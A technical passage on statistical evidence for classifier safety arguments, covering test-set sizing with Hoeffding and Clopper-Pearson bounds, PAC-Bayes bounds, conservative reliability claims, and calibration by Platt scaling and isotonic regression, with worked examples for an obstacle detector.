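The choice of method made a large difference to the "No Entry" sign detector, for which Pai derived a limit of 12.4% missed images and set a stricter requirement of 10% in testing. He calculates the number of test images from the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.012^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.001} \approx 26{,}393$$

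$\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap between the measured and the true miss rate. Pai sets it to 0.012, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%, as a margin of safety. The permitted doubt $\delta$ is 0.001, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence. He relates $\delta$ to the size of the hazard limit, although the two measure different things. *CORE-RL* (2026), which bounds the failure probability of learned control policies, distinguishes the confidence level, which accounts for the uncertainty of a finite test, from the limit, which is how much risk is tolerable in use.

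A safety argument only has to guard against the true miss rate being higher than the measured one, so the two-sided form is stricter than necessary. The table shows the effect of removing the sources of pessimism one at a time, for a detector that misses exactly 10% of the test images.

| Method | Claim supported | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided | within 1.2 points of the measured rate | 26,393 |
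| Hoeffding, upper side only | at most 11.2% | 23,986 |
| Exact binomial | at most 11.2% | about 6,500 |
| Exact binomial | at most 12.4% | about 1,750 |

Most of the saving comes from using the binomial distribution, which reduces the required number of images by almost three quarters even with Pai's margin. The last row omits that margin. This is defensible if the margin was meant only for chance variation, which the confidence level already covers, but not if it also had to cover differences between the test images and real airports. Pai calls his figure a pessimistic worst case and suggests using the normal approximation to reduce it. For a claim of 11.2%, the approximation gives about 5,970 images, which is slightly too few.

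The number of images needed also depends on how well the detector performs. If its true miss rate is 10%, it has only about an even chance of missing 10% or fewer of the test images, so its developers should aim for a lower true rate. A detector that missed none would need only 53 images to support the claim of 12.4%. All these figures are for independent images, not successive video frames.

### Why bounds from training data are usually looser

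The Clopper-Pearson bound requires a test set that was not used in building the classifier. Labelled images are expensive, and learning theory provides bounds that use the training data itself, so that developers need not set any aside. These bounds are usually much higher.

When a classifier is fixed before a fresh test, the bound only has to account for the chance that this one classifier did unusually well on the test. Training searches a huge number of possible classifiers for one that does well on the training data. Some bad classifiers will do well on that data by chance, and the search tends to find them, so a bound from training data must hold for every classifier the search might have picked. Bounds based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a type of model can produce, hold even for the worst of these classifiers. For modern networks, these bounds are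 typically "vacuous", meaning that they allow an error rate of 100%.

PAC-Bayes bounds are more refined. Before training, the developers assign a weight to each possible classifier, and they then pay a penalty that depends on how far training has moved away from these initial weights. A standard version, which holds with probability $1-\delta$, reads

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat L \,\|\, L) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

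where $\hat L$ is the error rate on the $n$ training examples, $L$ the true error rate, $Q_0$ the initial weighting, $Q$ the weighting after training, and $\mathrm{kl}$ and $\mathrm{KL}$ measure how far apart two rates or two weightings are. The penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(Q \| Q_0)$, and it tends to grow with the number of parameters. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and obtained a bound of 0.335. Its measured error on the separate test images was 0.163, and with the usual 10,000 test images an exact bound at the same confidence would be about 0.17. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best bound was 0.738, where random guessing would give 0.9.

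The gap has narrowed for models that need little additional training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies language models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. It adapts existing safety models with very small updates and measures the penalty by the number of bits needed to store the update. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the best 95% bounds were between 0.169 and 0.226. LoRA, a common method for updating large models, gave a bound of 1 in every case because its updates took up 0.8 to 28 million bits. The smallest updates can fit into 80 bits, which makes the penalty almost zero at this sample size. The bound then consists mainly of the error rate, which the restriction to small updates raised by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with LoRA.

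Lamb and colleagues present their method as a way to certify a model when labelled safety data are scarce, and they obtained informative bounds with only 792 examples. But a failure probability near 0.2 is far too high for most safety arguments. Developers with 300,000 labelled examples could set aside 30,000 as a test set. At error rates around 15%, the exact 95% bound would then be within half a percentage point of the observed rate, regardless of model size or training method.

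### Combining the bound and the doubt

A test supports an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence level, such as 0.001 at 95% confidence. However, the calculation for the whole vehicle often takes only one number, the probability that the classifier fails on the next demand. Engineers are tempted to enter 0.001 and ignore the remaining 5%.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) identifies a version of this reasoning in the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. The original requirement for the software of the reactor's main protection system was 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. At one stage, some seemed to argue that they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so a claim of 1 in 1,000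 was cautious enough to treat as true. The paper examines when this step is legitimate.

Suppose an engineer believes with probability $1-x$ that the failure probability is at most $y$. The remaining doubt is $x$. The most pessimistic assumption compatible with this belief is that the failure probability equals $y$ if the claim is right, and that the system fails on every demand if the claim is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

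$$(1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy$$

The engineer can use this number in further calculations without underestimating the risk. It is at least as large as the doubt $x$, so a claim held with 95% confidence gives at least 0.05, however small $y$ is. The experts at Sizewell would have needed 99.91% confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000 to justify the step to 1 in 1,000.

The same test supports many pairs, since a higher confidence level leaves less doubt but gives a higher bound. For 3,000 failure-free tests, the combined numbers are:

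| Confidence level | Upper bound $y$ | Combined number |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0010 | 0.0509 |
| 99% | 0.0015 | 0.0115 |
| 99.9% | 0.0023 | 0.0033 |
| 99.97% | 0.0027 | 0.0030 |
| 99.99% | 0.0031 | 0.0032 |

The lowest value is about 0.003, three times the 95% bound. It occurs when the doubt is $1/(n+1)$, here 1 in 3,001. An engineer who needs a single figure of 0.001 would therefore need many more than 3,000 tests.

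In the formula, confidence is a degree of belief about this particular classifier. A Clopper-Pearson bound does not supply such a belief by itself, so the engineer has to add a prior distribution or justify the belief in some other way. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible before testing, the Bayesian and classical calculations give almost the same result after failure-free testing. Bishop and colleagues state that 4,602 successful demands justify 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. This matches the uniform prior, while the classical calculation requires 4,603. With a different prior, the required number could be very different from the classical one.

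The worst case is also more pessimistic than the evidence warrants, because the formula assigns all the doubt to a classifier that fails on every demand, and such a classifier could not have passed 3,000 tests. Bishop and colleagues show that the combined number can be much lower if the engineer states a belief before testing and updates it with the results.

### Targets too low to test

The tables above imply a practical limit on how low a failure rate testing can demonstrate. In 1993, two papers independently argued that this limit is far above the failure rates required of the most critical systems.

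Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a failure. To meet the same limit, a control program that processes ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> inputs.

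Butler and Finelli then examined ways engineers hoped to avoid such long tests. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that just finding the last bug that kept a program from meeting its target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the program's average time to failure at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The most frequent faults show up first, and removing the rare ones that remain takes longer and achieves less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Developers who retrain a classifier after a failed test face the same difficulty, because the retrained network is a different classifier and the earlier successes do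 not automatically count for it.

Redundancy does not remove the need to measure very low failure rates. If three programs vote on each answer, and each fails independently on one input in a million, then at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But separately written programs do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. The designers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures, which must itself be extremely low. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal any, and the designers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

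Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. If an observer with no prior knowledge of a system sees it run without failure for a time $t_0$, they should assign a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ to it surviving a further time $t$. The probability of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore one half, so the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more. In their analysis, evidence of a good development process helps but does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

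By the rule of three, testing becomes impractical at the stricter hourly limits of IEC 61508. The weakest claim for SIL 1, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, requires 300,000 failure-free hours for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 test vehicles could complete them in about four months of continuous driving. The weakest claim for SIL 4 is a thousand times stricter and would take the same fleet more than 300 years.

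Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on a computer, because a very low failure rate per hour then becomes testable. A system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years to reach their aircraft target. For image classifiers, the supply of images limits testing, even though a computer can process stored images much faster than a vehicle encounters them. Without its radar, the obstacle classifier has a limit of 5 misses in a million and needs about 600,000 obstacles without a miss. If a vehicle meets one every ten hours, collecting them takes six million hours of driving.

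Simulated images would be quicker to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. They warned that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works correctly and whether the program that checks the answers is right. They also denied that their earlier paper implied a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, below which nobody can ever claim a failure probability. British nuclear guidance had set that limit for safety-critical software, but they thought the limit for each system depends on the kind of system, the available evidence and how much testing its developers can do.

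## Turning scores into probabilities with Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A Clopper-Pearson bound describes the obstacle classifier as a whole, but the vehicle has to react to one image at a time, and for a single image the classifier gives only a score. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as braking unnecessarily. The vehicle should then brake whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 1 in 100. Its designers can program this rule only if a score of 0.01 means a 1% chance of an obstacle, and for many classifiers it doesn't. Calibration adjusts the scores so that about 1% of images with a score of 0.01 contain an obstacle, and likewise for other scores.

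### What calibration means

Let $S$ be a score between 0 and 1, and let $Y$ be 1 if the image contains an obstacle and 0 if it does not. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that the score can take,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p$$

Of all the images with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% then contain an obstacle. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier calibration*, illustrate it with 123 rain forecasts from a paper of 1920:

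| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 70% or more | 9 | 8 | 89% |

A reliability diagram plots these numbers, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed share on the vertical. Perfect forecasts would lie on the diagonal. Here the points for the 20s and 30s lie just below it, and all those from 40% upwards lie above it because it rained more often than the forecasters predicted. Each point depends on only a few forecasts. If one of the eight rainy days in the 40–49% group had stayed dry, that group's observed share would have been 47% instead of 53%. Wider groups give steadier shares but hide differences within each group.

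An overconfident classifier's points lie along a line flatter than the diagonal. Images with a score of 0.95 might contain an obstacle only 85% of the time, and images with a score of 0.05 might contain one 15% of the time. For an underconfident classifier, the line is steeper.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be unable to tell the classes apart. Böken (2023), in *Improving Prediction Accuracy Using Dynamic Information*, gives the example of a classifier that assigns every case the same score, equal to the overall share of positive cases. Researchers therefore often compare calibration methods using measures that also reward separating the classes, such as the Brier score and the log-loss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The log-loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier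 gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower values are better for both.

### Why raw scores are not probabilities

Some classifiers produce scores that can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A support vector machine, for example, scores an input by its signed distance from the boundary between two classes, and this distance can be −3 or 12. Other classifiers output numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on false assumptions. Kull et al. give the example of naive Bayes, which treats every feature of an input as independent evidence. If two features carry the same information, naive Bayes counts that information twice, and its scores become too close to 0 or 1.

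A neural network usually ends with a softmax, a function that makes its outputs positive and sum to one. The outputs then have the form of probabilities, but their values can still be wrong. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and that researchers have linked this to overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by making its scores more extreme, even if its accuracy on new images no longer improves.

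The choice of training data can also distort the scores. Developers often discard most examples of a common class to get a balanced training set, and *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* warns that the resulting predictions are severely biased. Suppose half the training images contain an obstacle, but only 1 in 100 does in use. A score of 0.9 that was correct for the training mix means the odds of an obstacle are 9 to 1. In use, the ratio of obstacle images to clear images is 99 times lower, so the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

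### Fitting a sigmoid: Platt scaling

Platt (1999) proposed converting the scores of a support vector machine with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. For a raw score $f$, the probability is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(Af + B)}$$

The parameter $A$ is negative if higher scores indicate that an obstacle is more likely, and the curve is steeper the further $A$ is from zero. The parameter $B$ shifts the curve sideways, so that the probability is one half at $f = -B/A$.

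To find the two parameters, developers need a calibration set of labelled images that they did not use for training, because a classifier's scores on its own training images are usually too extreme. They choose the values of $A$ and $B$ that make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the curve gives image $i$ the probability $p_i$, this means minimising

$$F(A, B) = -\sum_i \big[\, t_i \ln p_i + (1 - t_i) \ln(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

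With the target $t_i$ equal to the label, 1 or 0, this is ordinary logistic regression with the score as its only input. Platt used slightly softer targets. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative cases in the calibration set, they are

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

For five positives and five negatives, the targets are 6/7 and 1/7. The positive target follows the same rule that gave an 11 in 12 chance of another success to a development method with ten successes in a row. Softer targets matter most when every obstacle in the calibration set scores higher than every clear image. With targets of 1 and 0, the best-fitting curve would then be infinitely steep, and all probabilities would be 0 or 1. With 1,000 cases of each class, the positive target is 0.999, so the softening has little effect on large calibration sets.

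Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that $F$ is convex, so any minimum a search finds is global. They also found errors in Platt's published pseudocode, including a step that used the last case's target for every case. Computing $1 - p$ directly also causes rounding errors. For $f = 1$, $A = -64$ and $B = 0$, the computed result is exactly zero, although the correct answer is a tiny positive number. Developers who care about small probabilities should therefore use a tested library such as LIBSVM, which includes the corrected version.

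For example, ten images might have scores from 1 to 10 and, in order, the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means an obstacle. Platt's method then gives $A = -0.284$ and $B = 1.564$. The fitted probability of an obstacle rises smoothly from 22% at a score of 1 to 78% at a score of 10. With unsoftened labels, it would rise more steeply, from 12% to 88%.

### When the sigmoid is the right shape

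Platt scaling is exact only for certain distributions of the scores. Böken proved that the sigmoid is correct if the density of the scores in each class $i$ has the form

$$p(f \mid y = i) = \gamma(f)\, \beta_i \exp(\alpha_i f)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same function for both classes and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are constants. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an obstacle at score $f$ are the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of the two densities. In this ratio $\gamma$ cancels, which leaves a constant times $\exp((\alpha_1 - \alpha_0) f)$. The logarithm of the odds is then a straight line in $f$, and the sigmoid has exactly this property. Böken also proved the converse, that the sigmoid can be correct only if the densities have this form.

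The condition holds for normal distributions with different means and the same variance. It also holds for exponential distributions and for gamma distributions with the same shape parameter, so Böken corrects the common claim that Platt scaling requires normal distributions. Suppose the scores of obstacles are normally distributed around 1 and the scores of clear images around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The correct curve is then $1/(1 + \exp(-2f))$, and a score of 1 means an 88% chance of an obstacle.

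If the variances differ, the formula needs a term in $f^2$, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*. If the scores of the clear images in the example have a standard deviation of 2, the chance of an obstacle is 77% at a score of 1 and 79% at a score of 2, but falls to 34% at 4 and 6% at 5. Very high scores then come mostly from clear images, because their scores are more widely spread. A Platt curve would assign these images the highest probabilities of an obstacle. Developers can look for such problems by plotting the scores of each class separately, though a calibration set may contain few cases at the extremes.

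Many classifiers already output scores between 0 and 1, and some software applies the sigmoid directly to them. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this version cannot properly correct an overconfident classifier and will distort one that is already calibrated. It is better to convert each score $s$ to its log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, before applying Platt scaling. Setting $A = -1$ and $B = 0$ then returns the original scores, so the method can leave a calibrated classifier unchanged. Reviewers of a safety argument that mentions "Platt scaling" should ask which version the developers used.

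### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, divides the log-odds by a single parameter $T$, the temperature, which developers choose by minimising the log-loss on the calibration set. For example, a score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. With $T = 2$, the odds fall to their square root, 7 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.875. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

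For two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling on the log-odds without the shift $B$. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct the bias from a balanced training set, which requires a shift. With more than two classes, it divides every softmax input by the same $T$. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the classifier's accuracy does not change. But one temperature may not suit every class. In a three-class test by Silva Filho and colleagues, temperature scaling improved calibration in one range of scores for two of the classes and worsened it elsewhere.

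### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression does not assume a particular curve. It requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. With the $n$ cases in order of score and labels $y_i$, it finds the fitted values $m_i$ that solve

$$\min_{m_1 \le m_2 \le \dots \le m_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - m_i)^2$$

Isotonic regression achieves the lowest Brier score on the calibration set of any non-decreasing curve. According to Böken, the same curve also gives the observed labels the highest probability possible under this constraint. Isotonic regression therefore follows the same principle as Platt scaling without softened targets, but chooses from far more curves.

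The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves isotonic regression quickly. It starts with each label as its own block and moves up through the scores. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average of its labels. It then compares the merged block with the one before and merges again if necessary.

In the ten-image example, the first two labels are 0 and stay as they are. The third is 1 and the fourth is 0, which violates the order, so the algorithm merges them into a block with the value 1/2. The fifth label, 0, is lower than 1/2 and joins the block, which now has the value 1/3. The sixth and seventh labels are 1, but the eighth is 0. Merging the seventh and eighth gives 1/2, which is lower than the sixth label, so all three form a block with the value 2/3. The last two labels are 1 and stay as they are.

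| Score | Label | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |

On these ten images, isotonic regression has a Brier score of 0.133, compared with 0.188 for Platt scaling. This doesn't show that isotonic regression would do better on new images, because its values were fitted to these ten.

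Calibrated probabilities of 0 and 1 need particular care. Isotonic regression assigns a probability of zero to images with scores of 1 and 2 because the calibration set had only two such images and neither contained an obstacle. This zero is an estimate from two cases, not an upper bound. If a later image with such a score did contain an obstacle, the log-loss would be infinite. Silva Filho and colleagues note that developers commonly replace 0 and 1 with values slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. A probability of 0.001 in a safety argument could therefore be a value that a developer chose without evidence.

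The blocks also give the same probability to scores that were originally different. In the example, ten scores become four probabilities, with a jump from 1/3 to 2/3 between scores of 5 and 6. A variant called centred isotonic regression places each block's value at the centre of the block and draws straight lines between the centres, which gives 0.44 at a score of 5 and 0.56 at a score of 6.

### Calibrators as black-box methods

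Both methods need only a list of scores and labels, not the network's weights or the images, so they work for any classifier that outputs a score. A developer can therefore calibrate a classifier bought from a supplier who keeps its design secret.

For the same reason, calibration does not show why the classifier fails. All images with the same score get the same probability, whatever they show. Suppose that 90% of the images with a calibrated score of 0.9 were taken during the day, and 95% of those contain an obstacle. The other 10% were taken at night, and only 45% of those contain one. The overall fraction with an obstacle is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But it understates the probability of an obstacle by 0.05 for daytime images and overstates it by 0.45 for night images.

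Calibration also cannot make the classifier better at separating obstacles from clear images. In the ten-image example, the obstacle with a score of 3 ranks below three clear images, and no rising curve can reverse that order. If the developers convert the braking threshold along with the scores, a strictly rising curve such as Platt's leaves the vehicle missing the same obstacles, so the failure probability is unchanged. Calibration can still help them choose a better threshold.

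### Data needs and typical errors

Platt scaling has two parameters to estimate, while the number of blocks in isotonic regression depends on the data. Isotonic regression therefore needs more cases and is more likely to overfit the calibration set. Böken cites a theoretical result that its average error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Platt scaling usually needs only four times as many if its sigmoid has the correct shape, but if the shape is wrong, some error remains however much data the developers collect. Wikipedia's *Platt scaling* gives the traditional advice that isotonic regression does better when enough data are available.

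Even a large calibration set may contain few of the scores that matter most for safety. If only 3 of its 1,000 obstacles have low scores, it provides little evidence about how often low-scoring images contain an obstacle, whichever method is used. Isotonic regression estimates this frequency almost entirely from those 3 obstacles and the obstacle-free images with similar scores. Platt scaling gives a smoother estimate, but it depends heavily on images with higher scores and on the assumption that the same sigmoid also fits at low scores.

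The largest recent comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), favours smooth curves. It tested dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each combining a dataset with a trained model, and ranked the methods mainly by how much they improved the Brier score. On two-class problems, the best three methods were Platt scaling on log-odds and two close relatives with one more parameter each, beta calibration and quadratic scaling. Applying the sigmoid directly to probabilities made the predictions worse in the largest set of experiments, 832 on tabular data. Centred isotonic regression outperformed the standard version, which suggests that the jumps between blocks make the predictions worse.

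Calibration helped most with images. In the 13 two-class image experiments, Platt scaling on log-odds ranked first and beat more than 80% of the other methods on average, while the uncalibrated scores beat fewer than 20%. These experiments are the closest match to the obstacle classifier, but they used only three image datasets.

Calibration can harm classifiers that are already good. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five methods to 21 kinds of classifier on tabular data. Platt scaling reduced the log-loss by 9.75% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases, so the average gain came from large improvements in some cases. Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score by 3.74% but slightly worsened the average log-loss, probably because a few confident errors can dominate the log-loss. The strongest classifiers seldom gained from calibration.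 Part of the harm may come from holding out data for calibration, which leaves less for training.

The ranking also depends on the measure. *Protected Probabilistic Classification Library* (Petej, 2025) used the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by score and averages the gap between the predicted and observed shares. On artificial data, isotonic regression reduced the average error from 0.057 to 0.038, while Platt scaling reduced it only to 0.049. Berta and colleagues warn in *CalArena* that such measures ignore any loss in separating the classes and favour methods that sort scores into groups, as isotonic regression does.

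Petej also swapped the class labels in half the test data to test the effect of a change in the data after calibration. The average error was 0.199 without calibration, 0.181 with Platt scaling and 0.187 with isotonic regression. Neither method can correct for a relationship between scores and labels that was absent from its calibration set.

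## Why a calibrated probability is not an upper bound

Suppose the developers calibrate the obstacle classifier, and the calibrated probability of a miss is 0.0004 for a typical obstacle. The hazard budget allows 0.0005. However careful the calibration was, this does not show that the classifier meets its limit. The 0.0004 is an average over many images, estimated from limited data, and it can easily be too low. It was also calculated without a confidence level, so a safety argument cannot state one.

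### One probability for many images

If a score of 0.8 is calibrated, 80% of the images with that score contain an obstacle, but the score does not show which ones. Silva Filho and colleagues cite the British weather service, which used to explain on its website that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong. One can judge such forecasts only over many days.

Böken's example of a classifier that gives every case the same score also shows that calibration can reveal little about a particular image. The classifier that misses 0.1% of obstacles by day and 2% at night has a failure probability of 0.29% on the vehicle that meets 90% of its obstacles by day. A program that ignores the image and always reports a 0.29% chance of a miss is perfectly calibrated on that vehicle, but the true chance of a miss at night is almost seven times as high. On the delivery van that meets half its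 obstacles at night, the average is 1.05%, so the program is not calibrated.

Calibration methods sometimes produce something close to this program. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examines 22 combinations of a task and a small language model that states its own confidence. The models used about 20 confidence levels on average, and isotonic regression reduced these to about 5. In the worst cases only one level remained, so every answer was assigned the same probability of being right.

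A Clopper-Pearson bound also applies to an average over the whole operational profile, and it guarantees nothing about a single image. But unlike a calibrated probability, it allows for the possibility that the data contained unusually few failures by chance.

### An estimate that can be too high or too low

Every classifier has a true calibration curve, which gives the actual share of obstacles at each score. Developers do not know this curve, so they estimate it from a calibration set, and a different set would give a different estimate. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024) illustrate this in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* by drawing 100 calibration sets from one known curve and applying isotonic regression to each. The fitted curves were close to the true one on average, but a single curve could be too high at some scores and too low at others. Developers have only one fitted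 curve and cannot tell where it is too high.

The ten-image example from the explanation of isotonic regression shows how large the error can be. The two images with the highest scores both contained an obstacle, so isotonic regression gave them an obstacle probability of 1. If the classifier answers "obstacle" for such images, its calibrated error probability is 0. This zero comes from two trials without a failure, for which the 95% upper bound is

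$$1 - 0.05^{1/2} \approx 0.78$$

Even a classifier that is wrong about half of such images would get two out of two right a quarter of the time. Platt scaling gives the two images error probabilities of 0.27 and 0.22, which are more plausible than zero but far below the upper bound of 0.78.

The gap between the calibrated probability and the upper bound narrows with more data, but it can remain large in relative terms. Allikivi and colleagues consider 1,000 cases, of which 999 are positive. If these cases form one block, isotonic regression sets the error probability to 0.001. The upper bound at 99% confidence is nearly seven times as high, at just under 0.007.

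Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression has a setting like the permitted doubt $\alpha$ in the Clopper-Pearson bound. Both fit the curve that best matches the data, so the estimated failure probability is about as likely to be too low as too high. A larger calibration set makes the errors smaller but does not make underestimates less likely.

### A simulation with known probabilities

With real data, the true probability is unknown, so nobody can count how often a calibrated probability is wrong. Allikivi and colleagues therefore generated 100 true calibration curves with probabilities between 0.9 and 1. From each curve they drew 500 calibration sets of 10,000 cases, and they applied eight methods to all 50,000 sets. They picked one score at random on each fitted curve and checked whether the fitted probability was higher than the true one.

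In their motivating example, a car sets its speed based on the probability that the road ahead is clear. If the road is clear, the gain is proportional to the speed. If there is an obstacle, the loss is the speed raised to some power. Suppose the loss is the square of the speed and the true probability of a clear road is 0.99. The table shows the result of using the speed that would be best if the calibrated probability were correct.

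| Calibrated probability of a clear road | Chosen speed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| 0.99 (correct) | 49.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.995 | 99.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.998 | 249.5 | −375.5 |

Understating the probability by 0.01 reduces the gain by a quarter, but overstating it by 0.005 eliminates the gain, and a slightly larger overstatement is disastrous.

Allikivi and colleagues tested three ordinary calibration methods and five methods designed to stay below the true probability. Where a method had a confidence level, it was 99%, so a valid method should overstate the probability in at most 1% of cases. They also tried each method with extra precautions, such as capping the highest probabilities.

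| Method | Overstated the true probability | With extra precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 55.3% | 49.1% |
| Beta calibration | 51.1% | 46.3% |
| Platt scaling | 50.4% | 49.4% |
| Simplified Venn-Abers | 40.3% | 38.6% |
| Merged isotonic blocks with Clopper-Pearson bounds | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Isotonic blocks with Clopper-Pearson bounds | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Cautious calibration, more complex version | 0.6% | 0.007% |
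| Cautious calibration, simple version | 0.2% | 0.007% |

The ordinary methods overstated the probability about half the time, so treating their output as an upper bound would give a confidence level of roughly 50%.

Some of the methods meant to be cautious also failed. The simplified Venn-Abers method adds the new case to the calibration set with a negative label and repeats the isotonic regression, but one extra case among 10,000 hardly changes the curve. The two methods with isotonic blocks calculate one Clopper-Pearson bound for each block, but the true probability can rise with the score within a block, so a bound that is right for the highest scores may be wrong for the lowest. When the version with unmerged blocks failed, it could greatly overstate the probability. Cautious calibration avoids this problem by calculating a separate bound for each score from the cases just below it.

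Every true curve in the simulation rose with the score, as cautious calibration assumes, which favours the method. The 99% applies to each score separately. More than 99% of the curves from cautious calibration overstated no probabilities, but on a few curves up to 17% of the probabilities were too high.

### Averaging the probabilities over a test set

A safety argument usually needs the failure probability of the whole classifier, which developers can estimate by averaging the calibrated error probabilities of many images. Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, calculate

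$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1 - r(x_i)\big)$$

where $r(x_i)$ is the calibrated probability that the classifier's answer for image $x_i$ is right. This $\hat\alpha$ is an estimated error rate and has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ of a confidence level. The method is attractive because the $m$ images need no labels.

A calibrated probability is still only an estimate of the failure probability. Isotonic regression averages the labels in each block, so its fitted probabilities always add up to the number of positive cases, which is 5 in the ten-image example. If the developers use their 1,000 obstacle images to fit the probability of a miss at each score, the fitted probabilities add up to 3, the number of misses, and their average is 0.003. This is the observed failure rate, whereas the 95% upper bound is 0.0077. Platt scaling gives a slightly higher average, 0.0034, only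 because of its softened targets.

The developers could also average over a million new images without labels. They would then know very precisely how often each score occurs, but they would still be estimating how scores relate to misses from three misses.

Ghandwani and colleagues compared such averages with the actual error rates on five image datasets, repeating each comparison with 100 random splits of the data. Isotonic regression was often accurate but mostly understated the error rate, even with large calibration sets. One likely reason is that the datasets have 10 to 1,000 classes. If the classifier chooses the class with the highest calibrated probability, it tends to choose classes whose probability the calibration has overstated. Histogram binning, which gives each range of scores its observed frequency, more often overstated the error rate, which is the safer mistake, but not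 when the calibration set was small.

### Why a low calibration error does not help

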